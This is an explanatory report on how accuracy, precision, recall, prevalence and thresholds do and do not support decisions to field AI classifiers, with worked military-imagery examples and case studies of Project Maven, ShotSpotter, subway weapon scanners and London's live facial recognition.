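# Accuracy, precision, recall and adversarial robustness as evidence for operational decisions about AI

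## What accuracy, precision and recall measure

Accuracy, precision and recall summarise how well a classifier sorts cases into categories. A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph or a blood test. An adversarial robustness score summarises how often the model still assigns the right label when somebody has deliberately altered the input to fool it. Developers report such figures for systems that read medical scans, match faces for the police, screen luggage and search military imagery.

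The people who receive the figures, such as a commander or a hospital board, usually have to decide whether to field the system, field it with limits (only over certain terrain, say, or only with a second person checking each alert) or reject it. An evaluator's job is to inform that choice. The choice concerns what will happen on a real task with real users, but the figures describe what happened on one particular set of test cases. How well the test results indicate what will happen in use depends partly on exactly what the figures count.

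### From an input to an alert

A hypothetical classifier looks for missile launchers in satellite images. Software cuts each image into small square tiles, and the classifier uses each tile's pixels to compute a score, typically between 0 and 1. The score is higher the more the tile resembles the launcher tiles in the classifier's training data.

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and the system then raises an alert on every tile that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.7, a tile that scores 0.83 produces an alert, but one that scores 0.64 doesn't, and the analyst never learns that it was close to the threshold.

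A score of 0.83 can safely be read as an 83% chance of a launcher only if somebody has checked that about 83% of the tiles with such scores contain one, a property statisticians call calibration. Error counts depend on the threshold at which the model is used. If the unit raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, the number of false alarms and the number of launchers found will each fall or stay the same. Precision and recall figures reported without a threshold therefore don't describe a system that anyone could use.

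### The four outcomes and the formulas

To score the model, evaluators need tiles for which they already hold an answer that they treat as correct, the ground truth. A positive is a tile that contains a launcher and a negative is a tile that does not. Since the system either raises an alert or stays silent, each tile ends in one of four outcomes, and the table that counts them is the confusion matrix. Suppose that the evaluators of the invented classifier run it on 1,000 tiles with a launcher and 1,000 without:

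| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 900 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 910 |
| **No alert** | 100 false negatives (FN) | 990 true negatives (TN) | 1,090 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

All the usual measures are fractions built from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Invented launcher classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 1,890 / 2,000 = 94.5% |
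| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 910 = 98.9% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 94.2% |

Precision and recall differ mostly in their denominators. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity and radar engineers call probability of detection, is the share of launcher-containing tiles that the model found. Precision is the share of alerts that were right. A commander needs recall to judge whether a launcher in the area would escape notice, while an analyst needs precision to decide whether to believe an alert. People easily confuse the two, but doing so does little harm in this example because both are high.

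Recall and the false positive rate each use only one column of the confusion matrix. Adding more empty tiles to the test would therefore not change recall, and the false positive rate would stay about the same if the new tiles were like the old ones. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on how common launchers are. The 98.9% precision is high largely because the evaluators put a launcher in half of the tiles, and it would drop sharply wherever launchers are rare.

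Accuracy also has the weakness of counting a missed launcher and a false alarm as equal errors. A second invented classifier, with the first one's error counts reversed, misses 10 of the 1,000 launchers and raises 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is again 94.5%, but its recall is 99%, its precision 90.8% and its false positive rate 10%. A unit that must find every launcher before it fires would probably want this classifier, but a unit with two analysts to check the alerts might find it unusable because it raises ten times as many false alarms on the same number of empty tiles.

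F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. This limits how much a model can raise its score by improving one at the expense of the other. A model that raised an alert on every tile in the test would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an ordinary average of 75% but an F1 of 66.7%. However, F1 weights precision and recall equally, whatever the mission requires, and ignores true negatives. The second classifier's F1 is 94.7%, only half a point above the first's, so F1 provides very little basis for choosing between them.

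Real figures often come with less detail than this. Project Maven, which the Pentagon established in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A War on the Rocks commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, gives the most recent public test result for Maven second-hand. As of 2024, Maven identified objects with 60% accuracy in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts.

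The gap may have been as bad as it looks, but we can't tell from the two percentages whether Maven mostly missed objects, detected objects that weren't there, or misidentified objects it had found. The percentages also compare Maven with analysts, although its purpose is to help analysts look in the right place. Comparing analysts' performance with and without Maven would be more useful for deciding whether to field it.

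### Model performance and operational effectiveness

That comparison would measure what military testers call operational effectiveness, which is how well a system accomplishes its mission when its real operators use it in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, except generative AI and some other advanced types. It treats operational effectiveness separately from the performance of the model. Testers must evaluate the model, for example on accuracy, precision, recall and robustness against adversarial inputs, and must also determine the whole system's operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, where it applies, lethality.

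The glossary definitions of precision and recall match the formulas above. The glossary defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications "over a specific dataset", a qualification that matters when the figure is quoted without its dataset. Elsewhere in the manual, in a passage on how people and machines work together, the Department of Defense uses "accuracy" to mean how often the system as a whole correctly performs its assigned tasks. The invented launcher classifier could reach 94.5% in the glossary's sense and do far worse in the other, for instance because the display makes its alerts hard to find among those of six other sensors. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which sense the testers meant.

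The manual's wording gives more weight to testing the model inside the system than to testing it as a standalone component. Operational testing of the standalone model "may" include activities such as mapping what the model can do to what the mission requires, whereas testing inside the system "must" include the model's interaction with other components and with the human-machine team, as well as the consequences of potential errors. The overall test strategy has to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will derive others to suit the mission. The manual doesn't define operational effectiveness or give a rule for converting a recall of 90% into an amount of it. No general rule could exist, because the conversion depends on the mission.

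The distinction follows an older one between developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing helps engineers design a system and verifies that it meets its technical specifications. Operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish the mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. For aircraft, developmental testing traditionally had to end before operational testing began. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), concludes that this sequence does not work for AI, because developers have to keep retraining models as operating conditions change. Each retraining produces a model with its own confusion matrix, so recall measured before retraining may not describe the version in use. The Department of Defense still issues separate guidance for developmental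 testing, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

The relationship between technical and operational performance has to be tested, and the evidence will differ from system to system. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of performance "may not correlate directly" with operational performance, so testers should revise their metrics as they learn (CNAS, 2025). That caution seems right. Higher recall at the same false positive rate will rarely make operational results worse, but it may not improve them noticeably.

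### Whether the manual still applies

Manual 5000.101 remains in effect on paper. The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) lists its policies in *DoW Issuances*, which has entries from 2026 and still includes the manual under its original date of 9 December 2024, with no change recorded. The manual may be revised soon. In a March 2026 update to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), GAO reported that the department planned to rewrite its policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year, though the update does not name this manual.

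Enforcement of the manual is a weaker point. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a team with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, and that he listed test and evaluation among the barriers to remove. The manual is departmental policy, so the team could in principle waive its requirements. The office that issued it has also shrunk from 126 staff to 30, and 90 programmes have been removed from its oversight, according to GAO figures in The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

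Mission-level evidence is still a stated aim of the department. GAO notes that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission. But a system may not have passed an independent operational test just because a manual requires one, so a buyer should ask for the results.

### From a test score to a mission result

A classifier's recall can be much higher than the share of targets a unit reaches. Suppose the hypothetical launcher classifier has a recall of 90%, analysts recognise 80% of its correct alerts as genuine and pass them on, and the launcher is still in place half of the time when a response arrives. The unit then reaches 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 36% of the launchers, far fewer than the nine out of ten a commander might expect from the recall alone. Improving the model's recall to 99% would raise this to about 40%. Keeping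 the original model but responding fast enough to find the launcher in place three times out of four would raise it to 54%.

Even this calculation takes for granted that recall in the field will equal recall in the test. The full inference from the score to the mission rests on several assumptions, any of which can fail:

1. **The ground truth is correct.** If the annotators took fuel trucks for launchers, the test rewarded the model for making the same mistake.
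2. **The test tiles resemble the tiles that the unit will collect**, in terrain, weather and sensor, and, for precision and accuracy, in how often a launcher appears at all.
3. **The fielded model behaves like the tested one.** The threshold has to be the same, and so does the model; the Department of Defense tells testers to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model for different hardware.
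4. **The launcher crews do not adapt.** Crews who learn what triggers an alert can use nets, paint or decoys to change what the satellite sees.
5. **Operators respond well to the alerts.** They have to notice them in time, believe the correct ones and doubt the false ones.
6. **A correct alert leads to a useful action.** Somebody must be able to reach the launcher before it moves, and reaching it must serve the purpose of the mission.

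## Turning the mission into measures and pass marks

Before they run a test, evaluators need to know what to measure and what result would be good enough. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022) that teams often use the measures they already know, whether or not those measures provide the information they need. A pass mark of "90% accuracy" chosen that way is not based on the mission. It is safer to establish what the mission requires first, and then what the model must do to meet those requirements.

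### Working back from the mission

For the invented launcher classifier, the evaluators have to settle four things before doing any arithmetic:

1. The decision that an alert feeds. Here an alert makes an analyst open a tile and look at it, which costs little if the alert is wrong. If an alert released a weapon instead, the same error rates would be intolerable.
2. What counts as a positive. A launcher may be under netting, or half outside the tile, or an inflatable decoy. If decoys count as negatives, every alert on a good decoy is a false positive, even though nobody may be able to tell the difference from a single image.
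3. The unit to score. The commander wants to reach launchers, so recall should be the share of launchers found, not the share of tiles. Analysts have a fixed number of hours a day, so they need to know the number of false alarms per day.
4. The cost of each error. A missed launcher can still fire, while a false alarm takes up about two minutes of an analyst's time.

The consequences of each kind of error also matter later, when somebody chooses the threshold, and one model may need different pass marks on different missions. Turri and colleagues imagine a model that detects military vehicles from overhead. False positives matter more on a short reconnaissance mission, when the user must decide quickly, while misses matter more in long-term surveillance, when there is more time to check alerts.

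Suppose the commander wants to reach half of the launchers present on a given day. In the invented example, analysts recognise 80% of the correct alerts, and a fast response finds 75% of the launchers still in place. The classifier must therefore find 0.50 / (0.80 × 0.75) = 83% of the launchers. With the slower response, which finds only half of the launchers still in place, the required recall would be 125%. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the commander would have to speed up the response or lower the target.

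The analysts' time sets the limit on false alarms. If two analysts each spend five hours a day on alerts, at two minutes per alert, they can check 300 a day. If the satellite covers 10,000 square kilometres a day and each tile is 250 metres across, there are 160,000 tiles, so the false positive rate can be at most 300 / 160,000, or about 0.19%. The classifier's rate in the invented test was 1%, which would mean about 1,600 false alarms and 53 hours of checking every day. The classifier passes on recall, assuming that its 90% per tile carries over to launchers, but it produces more than five times as many false alarms as the analysts can check.

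For military testers, the share of launchers that the classifier finds would be a measure of performance, because it describes how well a component works. The matching measure of effectiveness is the share of launchers that the unit reaches before they move, because reaching them in time is the purpose of the mission. The pass marks are 83% for the first and 50% for the second, and a test report should state both.

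Pass marks also have to be testable. In its guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense asks test teams to check both that a requirement is testable in principle and that they could put together a workable test programme for it. "Improves awareness of launcher activity" would fail that check, while "Finds 83% of launchers with no more than 300 false alarms a day over 10,000 square kilometres" would pass if the testers can get enough images of launchers.

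### How the unit changes the score

The choice of unit can turn a poor score into a good one, or the reverse. Suppose a drone films each vehicle for 20 frames, and a hypothetical detector has a 50% chance of finding the vehicle in each frame. Its recall per frame is 50%. But if the system reports a vehicle whenever at least 5 of the 20 frames contain a detection, and misses in different frames are independent, its recall per vehicle is 99.4%. This is because the detector finds each vehicle in ten frames on average, and only five are needed.

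Neighbouring frames are rarely independent, though. If half of the vehicles stand under trees, the detector might miss those in every frame and find the others in every frame. Recall would then be 50% per vehicle as well as per frame. Evaluators should therefore count the vehicles that the system finds in test videos rather than calculate that number from recall per frame.

The false alarm rate per frame can mislead in the opposite direction. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour. If the detector raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of frames with no vehicle in them, an hour of empty road produces 90 frames with false alarms. An analyst might see 90 separate false alarms, one every 40 seconds. But if a single rock caused all 90, software that links detections of the same object would show the analyst only one. The rule of 5 frames in 20 would remove nearly all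 of the brief, scattered errors but not the repeated detections of the rock.

Measuring over a longer period raises both the chance of finding the target and the chance of at least one false alarm. If a satellite photographs the same empty tile every day for 30 days, and each image has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the month is 26%. A report that gives recall per month but false alarms per image makes the system look better than it would if both were measured over the same period.

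### Scores for object detectors

The launcher classifier gives one score to a whole tile. An object detector also draws a box around each object it finds, so evaluators need a rule for deciding whether a box is close enough to the true one. They usually use intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 when the boxes match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. Many tests treat a box as correct if the value is at least 0.5.

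Suppose the true box around a launcher is 10 metres square and the detector draws one of the same size. If the drawn box is 3 metres too far to one side, the intersection over union is 0.54 and the launcher counts as found. At 3.5 metres it is 0.48, so the detection counts as a false positive and the launcher as a false negative. An analyst who only needs to know where to look would not care about the extra half metre, but a weapon that aims at the centre of the box might miss in both cases.

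The most common summary score for detectors is mean average precision. Evaluators rank all detections of one class, say launchers, from the highest confidence score to the lowest. They go down the list and calculate the precision so far at each correct detection. The average precision for that class is the sum of these precisions divided by the number of real launchers, so launchers that the detector never found count as zero. Some benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve first, which changes the result slightly. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. Some benchmarks also average over several cut-offs for intersection over union.

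For example, a test contains four launchers and the detector makes five detections. From highest score to lowest, they are correct, correct, false, correct and false. Precision is 1 at the first correct detection, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The detector misses the fourth launcher, which counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69.

That calculation does not include time or area. The average precision would be 0.69 whether the two false alarms came from 4 square kilometres of imagery or from 400, although the number of false alarms per square kilometre would differ by a factor of 100. It would also stay at 0.69 if the detector made another thousand false detections that all scored below the last correct one. Average precision also summarises the whole ranked list, while a unit in the field uses one threshold. To find the number of false alarms per hour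 or per square kilometre, evaluators have to fix the threshold, run the detector on a known quantity of typical imagery and count the false alarms.

An average over classes can hide poor performance on the class that matters. Macro averaging takes the mean of the scores for each class, so every class has equal weight. Micro averaging adds up the counts for all classes first, so common classes dominate. If a detector finds 950 of 1,000 trucks and 5 of 10 launchers, its macro-averaged recall is 72.5% and its micro-averaged recall is 94.6%, but it misses half of the launchers. Mean average precision is a macro average, which gives rare classes some protection, but a detector with an average precision of 0.80 on each of 19 kinds of civilian vehicle and 0.20 on launchers would still have a mean of 0.77. A unit looking for launchers should ask for the launcher figures separately.

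### From a safety limit to a required recall

The commander in the invented example chose the target of reaching half of the launchers. Civil aviation starts from firmer numbers, because regulatory guidance ties the severity of a failure to a tolerable probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to turn such a probability into a requirement on a neural network. Its example is an emergency braking system for aircraft taxiing at an airport. The network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. Pilots still watch for the signs too, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

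The derivation then goes as follows:

1. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the ways in which components can cause a failure, divides that allowance between the components. After an adjustment for how many signs an aircraft passes on a flight, the network and its supporting software may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
2. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time leave enough time for 12 images of the sign.
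3. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more.
4. If the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability *p*, independently of the other images, the probability of missing the sign altogether is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*). Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
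5. The sum reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network needs a recall of at least 90% on test images.

At exactly 90%, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000 that the system misses the sign, a quarter of the limit. So a modest recall per image is enough to meet a strict limit per sign, which is the earlier point about video frames in reverse.

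The weak point is again the assumption of independence. Pai accepts that successive images from one camera are not independent, and he uses the formula only to set requirements. Testers have to use real sequences of images to show that a system has met them. If all of the network's misses fell on the same few dirty or half-hidden signs, it could reach 90% recall while the system missed one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

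The requirements also ignore false alarms. Pai assumes that nothing else at the airport could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, so a network that reported a sign in every image would meet them. He acknowledges that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic. The numbers also depend on modelling choices. Pai criticises an earlier analysis of the same braking system, which used a different probability formula and five confirming images instead of six, and required a recall of only 81%.

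A 90% pass mark with a published derivation is still much better than one chosen because it is a round number, since anyone who doubts it can see which assumption to challenge.

The method is harder to apply when several models feed one another. *T&E of Complex AI Use Cases* (Reeder and Chartnetzki, 2023), a presentation from the research organisation MITRE, describes a system that sorts foreign-language documents for disaster relief. One component turns scanned pages into text, others pick out names and key terms, another translates, and the last puts the documents into categories. The analysts need good precision and recall in the final sorting. The component with the highest score may not give the best result there, because a later stage can correct some errors and make others worse. Reeder and Chartnetzki call setting minimum requirements for components "more art than science". In such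 cases it seems wiser to set the firm pass mark for the final output and use the component scores mainly to find faults.

### Whether the score supports the decision

All of these derivations assume that the test measures the quantity the decision needs. Designers of psychological and educational tests treat this as a question of validity, meaning whether a score supports the use made of it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning. On the account it adopts, validity belongs to a particular use of a score rather than to the test, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another.

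ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. When another team rebuilt the collection by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence about which of two models classifies images better, but much weaker evidence about how often either will be right on other images. A buyer could reasonably use such a benchmark to choose between two suppliers, but not to claim that the winner meets the pass mark.

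Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps: state the conclusion you want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the score, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For the launcher classifier, "the unit will detect 90% of launchers" might become "the classifier finds 90% of uncovered launchers in clear desert images from this satellite". Reading the score correctly does not by itself justify acting on it. A rule for acting on scores must also account for the benefits and drawbacks of the action, treat the relevant groups fairly and avoid harmful wider effects.

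In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) turn part of this into a test evaluators can run. They ask whether two cases with the same benchmark evidence could require different actions. If so, the benchmark evidence is not enough to make the decision, and processing it further will not help.

In one experiment, Mansouri and Arai used 15 models' public predictions of a material's formation energy, the energy change when the material forms from its elements. The decision, however, was whether the material's band gap, an electronic property that helps determine how well it conducts, was above 1 electronvolt. For each new candidate material, they took the majority answer among materials with similar predicted formation energies. This was wrong for 20.3% of the candidates.

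They then tried a more cautious rule, which decided immediately only when all the similar materials had the same answer and otherwise looked up the band gap. False decisions fell to 0.128%. But the rule decided only 2.46% of cases immediately, so nearly all of the improvement came from obtaining the band gaps themselves. By their calculation, the cautious rule is worthwhile if obtaining one band gap costs less than about 21% of what a false decision costs. In a similar experiment on toxicity tests, where the simple rule was wrong only 1.19% of the time, the break-even point was about 1.2%.

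The band-gap case is somewhat artificial, since someone who needed a band gap would not normally choose a formation-energy benchmark. In a separate check of how much the predictions helped, Mansouri and Arai obtained an error of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is no better than always giving the more common answer. The experiment is still useful because it measures a mistake that is much harder to notice when the two quantities have similar names, as often happens with "accuracy".

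### ShotSpotter

A dispute over gunshot detection shows how this happens. American police departments use ShotSpotter, a system of microphones, to locate gunfire. Software picks out sounds that might be shots, an employee of the vendor, now called SoundThinking, listens to the recording, and the police receive an alert if the employee judges it to be gunfire. SoundThinking claims an accuracy of 97%.

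According to ShotSpotter, the figure came directly from police departments' reports to the company. The *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which ShotSpotter commissioned from Edgeworth Economics, explains that ShotSpotter collects information from customers on possible errors and decides whether an error occurred. The auditors confirmed a rate of 97.69%. But an error that no customer reports doesn't lower the rate, and officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether there was a shot. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) make this criticism and add that the company has not published false positive and false negative rates under realistic conditions.

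Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* reports that some customers report possible errors much more often than others, but the accuracy rate does not appear to depend on how much they report. That is some evidence against lazy reporting as the explanation for the 97% accuracy rate, but it can't rule out errors that even a diligent customer couldn't discover.

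*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) instead counted what officers found when they arrived. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that a lack of evidence does not make an alert false. The gunman may have picked up the shell casings, witnesses may have left or refused to talk, and officers may have arrived late or had little time to search. This objection is fair, so the 9% is better read as a rough lower bound on the share of alerts that were real gunfire, and the 97% as roughly an upper bound. Neither source provides a way to narrow the gap. Independent tests with real shots and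 fireworks at known times would help, because the testers would know which sounds were gunfire.

SoundThinking also cites a "false positive rate" of 0.5%. This seems to mean the share of alerts that were false, or one minus precision, because the company says the rate would be roughly 90% if every unconfirmed alert were counted as false. Calculating a false positive rate in the usual sense would require a count of all the bangs that were not gunshots, including those the system correctly ignored.

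Which figure a city should use depends on its decision. If it is deciding whether the alerts justify the officers' time, the share of alerts that lead to evidence of a crime is directly relevant, even if every alert was real gunfire. If it wants to learn about shootings that nobody reports, it should count the additional victims and crime scenes that the alerts reveal. SoundThinking says, based on its own analysis, that its alerts in Chicago identified over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 calls did. The company's contractual pass mark of 90% accuracy measures neither, so a system could meet it even if nine out of ten responses produced no evidence of a crime.

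New York had much the same argument. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) found that alerts identified confirmed shootings 13% of the time. The Comptroller recommended performance standards that took better account of unconfirmed alerts, but the police did not agree. SoundThinking (2024) objected that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and ignored whether the system helps police respond quickly and save lives. The company is right that quick responses and lives saved are measures of effectiveness that a city should care about, but its 97% figure doesn't measure them either.

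A city that wants to compare the accuracy of ShotSpotter alerts with that of 911 calls has to decide before the first alert arrives what officers will record, or it may not have the data afterwards. Evaluators in Fayetteville could not make this comparison because the available records did not show whether officers had verified the reported gunshots at the scene, according to the Wilson Center at Duke Law's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*.

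## How rare targets change precision in the field

In the invented launcher test, 98.9% of the classifier's alerts were correct, but the evaluators had put a launcher in half of the tiles. Nearly all tiles in real satellite imagery have no launcher. If one tile in a thousand contains a launcher, more than nine out of ten alerts will be false, even if the classifier classifies both kinds of tile as accurately as it did in the test.

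### Calculating precision from prevalence

Precision depends on the recall *r*, the false positive rate *f* and the prevalence *p*, which here is the share of tiles that contain a launcher. Out of *N* tiles, *pN* contain a launcher, and the classifier finds *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* tiles are empty, and the classifier raises false alarms on *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of them. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels *N* and leaves:

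precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the satellite photographs 100,000 tiles in a day and 100 of them contain a launcher, so *p* is 0.001. With the recall of 90% and false positive rate of 1% from the invented test, the day's confusion matrix looks like this:

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
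| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 / 1,089, or 8.3%. The two analysts can check 300 alerts a day, little more than a quarter of the total. If they opened the alerts in random order, they would see about 25 of the 90 launchers the classifier found.

Accuracy does not reveal the problem. It rises from 94.5% in the balanced test to 99.0% (98,991 / 100,000), because nearly every tile is now empty and the classifier is right about 99% of empty tiles. A model that never raised an alert would find no launchers and still be 99.9% accurate.

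| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model that never raises an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 98.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alert is correct equal the odds that a tile contains a launcher, multiplied by *r*/*f*. For this classifier, *r*/*f* is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. In the balanced test the starting odds were 1 to 1, so there were 90 correct alerts for each false one. In the field they are 1 to 999, so there are about 11 false alerts for each correct one.

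Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate would lift it to 15.3%. The second invented classifier, with 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate, would raise 9,990 false alarms a day in the field, and its precision would fall from 90.8% to 1.0%.

An evaluator who knows what precision the mission needs can solve the formula for the false positive rate. If the required precision is *q*:

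*f* = *rp*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))

For half of the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate must be about 0.09%, or 90 false alarms a day. Matching the 98.9% precision from the balanced test would require a rate of about 0.001%, or one false alarm a day. The 0.19% limit based on the analysts' working hours would give a precision of about a third, so a unit that wants its analysts to trust an alert may need a stricter limit than one that only wants them to finish the queue. The usual way to lower the false positive rate is to raise the threshold, which also reduces recall somewhat. A precision-recall curve plots the trade-off between precision and recall for one prevalence at a time.

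### Weapon scanners and face matching

Two public screening systems had very different precision, although real positives were rare among the people each screened. New York police tested Evolv weapon scanners in the subway for 30 days. They made 2,749 scans at 20 stations and counted 118 false positives, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They recovered 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reported.

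London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition. Cameras film people in the street, and software compares each face with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the system scanned more than 3 million faces and falsely flagged 10 people, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Jacques (2025) reports a total of 2,077 alerts in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

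| | Subway scanners | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 2,749 scans | over 3 million faces |
| Correct alerts | 12, if each knife set off one alarm | 2,067 |
| False alerts | 118 | 10 |
| Correct alerts per 10,000 screened | 44 | 7 |
| False alerts as a share of everyone screened | 4.29% | 0.0003% |
| Precision | 9% | 99.5% |

The Met's precision was higher than the subway scanners' because its false positive rate was about 13,000 times lower, at one false alert per 300,000 faces. Its correct alerts, at about 7 per 10,000 faces, were rarer than the knives in the New York subway and close to the prevalence in the launcher example, but they still far outnumbered the false alerts.

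That rate depends on how the police configure the system. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a report for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that the Met was using in 2022. It found no false positives at a threshold of 0.64, which the Met typically uses. At the software's default of 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, it found about one false positive for every 6,000 people who passed the camera.

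Longer watchlists make false alerts more likely, because the software compares every face with more photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) treats the false alert rate as proportional to the length of the list when the rate is small. With a list of 18,000, about the size the Met used in 2026, Mansfield's rate of 1 in 6,000 would become about 1 in 3,300. At 7 correct alerts per 10,000 faces, precision would then be about 70%.

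The National Physical Laboratory also cites College of Policing guidance that suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A system that only just met this would have a precision of about 41% on the Met's crowds, so most of its alerts would be wrong. Earlier versions of the software had a rate of about 1 in 1,000, according to Mansfield. At the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, 95 of 96 alerts were false. In 2025, 96 of 98 were correct, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

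Both forces publish false alerts as a share of everyone screened. Critics of the scanners have instead divided by the number of alarms. A commentary from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, divides the 118 false alarms by 130 alarms and calls the result a false positive rate of 90%. In standard terms, that is one minus precision. It is still useful to an officer about to search a bag, who needs to know how often an alarm is right. The 4.29% is more useful to a rider who carries no weapon, because it is close to the chance of a false alarm on each scan.

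Over a whole year, the Met's false alerts look low as a share of either faces scanned or alerts, but this isn't true of every deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a deployment in Harlesden on 26 June with 5,414 faces and six alerts, one of them false. The list reports this as a false alert rate of 0.018%, which is the share of faces, but 17% of the alerts were false. The list's rates also need checking. It gives 0.00008% for Uxbridge on 1 October, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times as high.

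### What the published rates leave out

ABC News noted that the New York police did not say how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused. According to ArcaMax, the police also did not give some details about the knives. Those details matter because the mayor had promoted the scanners mainly as a way to find guns. If only guns count as positives, none of the 130 alarms was correct.

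The Legal Aid Society calls the trial "objectively a failure" in *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns*. Finding no guns is weak evidence for that, since the people scanned may not have been carrying any. To measure recall, testers would have to walk through the scanners with guns. The false alarms are stronger evidence. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanners caught every gun, police would still face about 430 false alarms for each one found.

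Nobody knows the Met's recall on the street either. Its deployment list doesn't record people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, and officers would have no way to count them. The 2,067 correct alerts could represent nine in ten or three in ten of the watchlisted people who passed the cameras, and precision would be 99.5% in both cases.

Mansfield got around this by sending volunteers through the crowds at five real deployments and later running the video against watchlists that contained their photographs. The software recognised them 89% of the time at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.64, recall on the same video would be 89% or lower. The volunteers were also told not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the camera, whereas somebody avoiding the police would have good reason to look down.

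The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that police did not want to arrest most of the people the system flagged. The Met's 962 arrests equal 46% of its alerts. However, its watchlist also includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers check for breaches of court conditions, so the software can correctly identify someone without this leading to an arrest. As with ShotSpotter alerts, a correct match does not establish that the stop was worthwhile.

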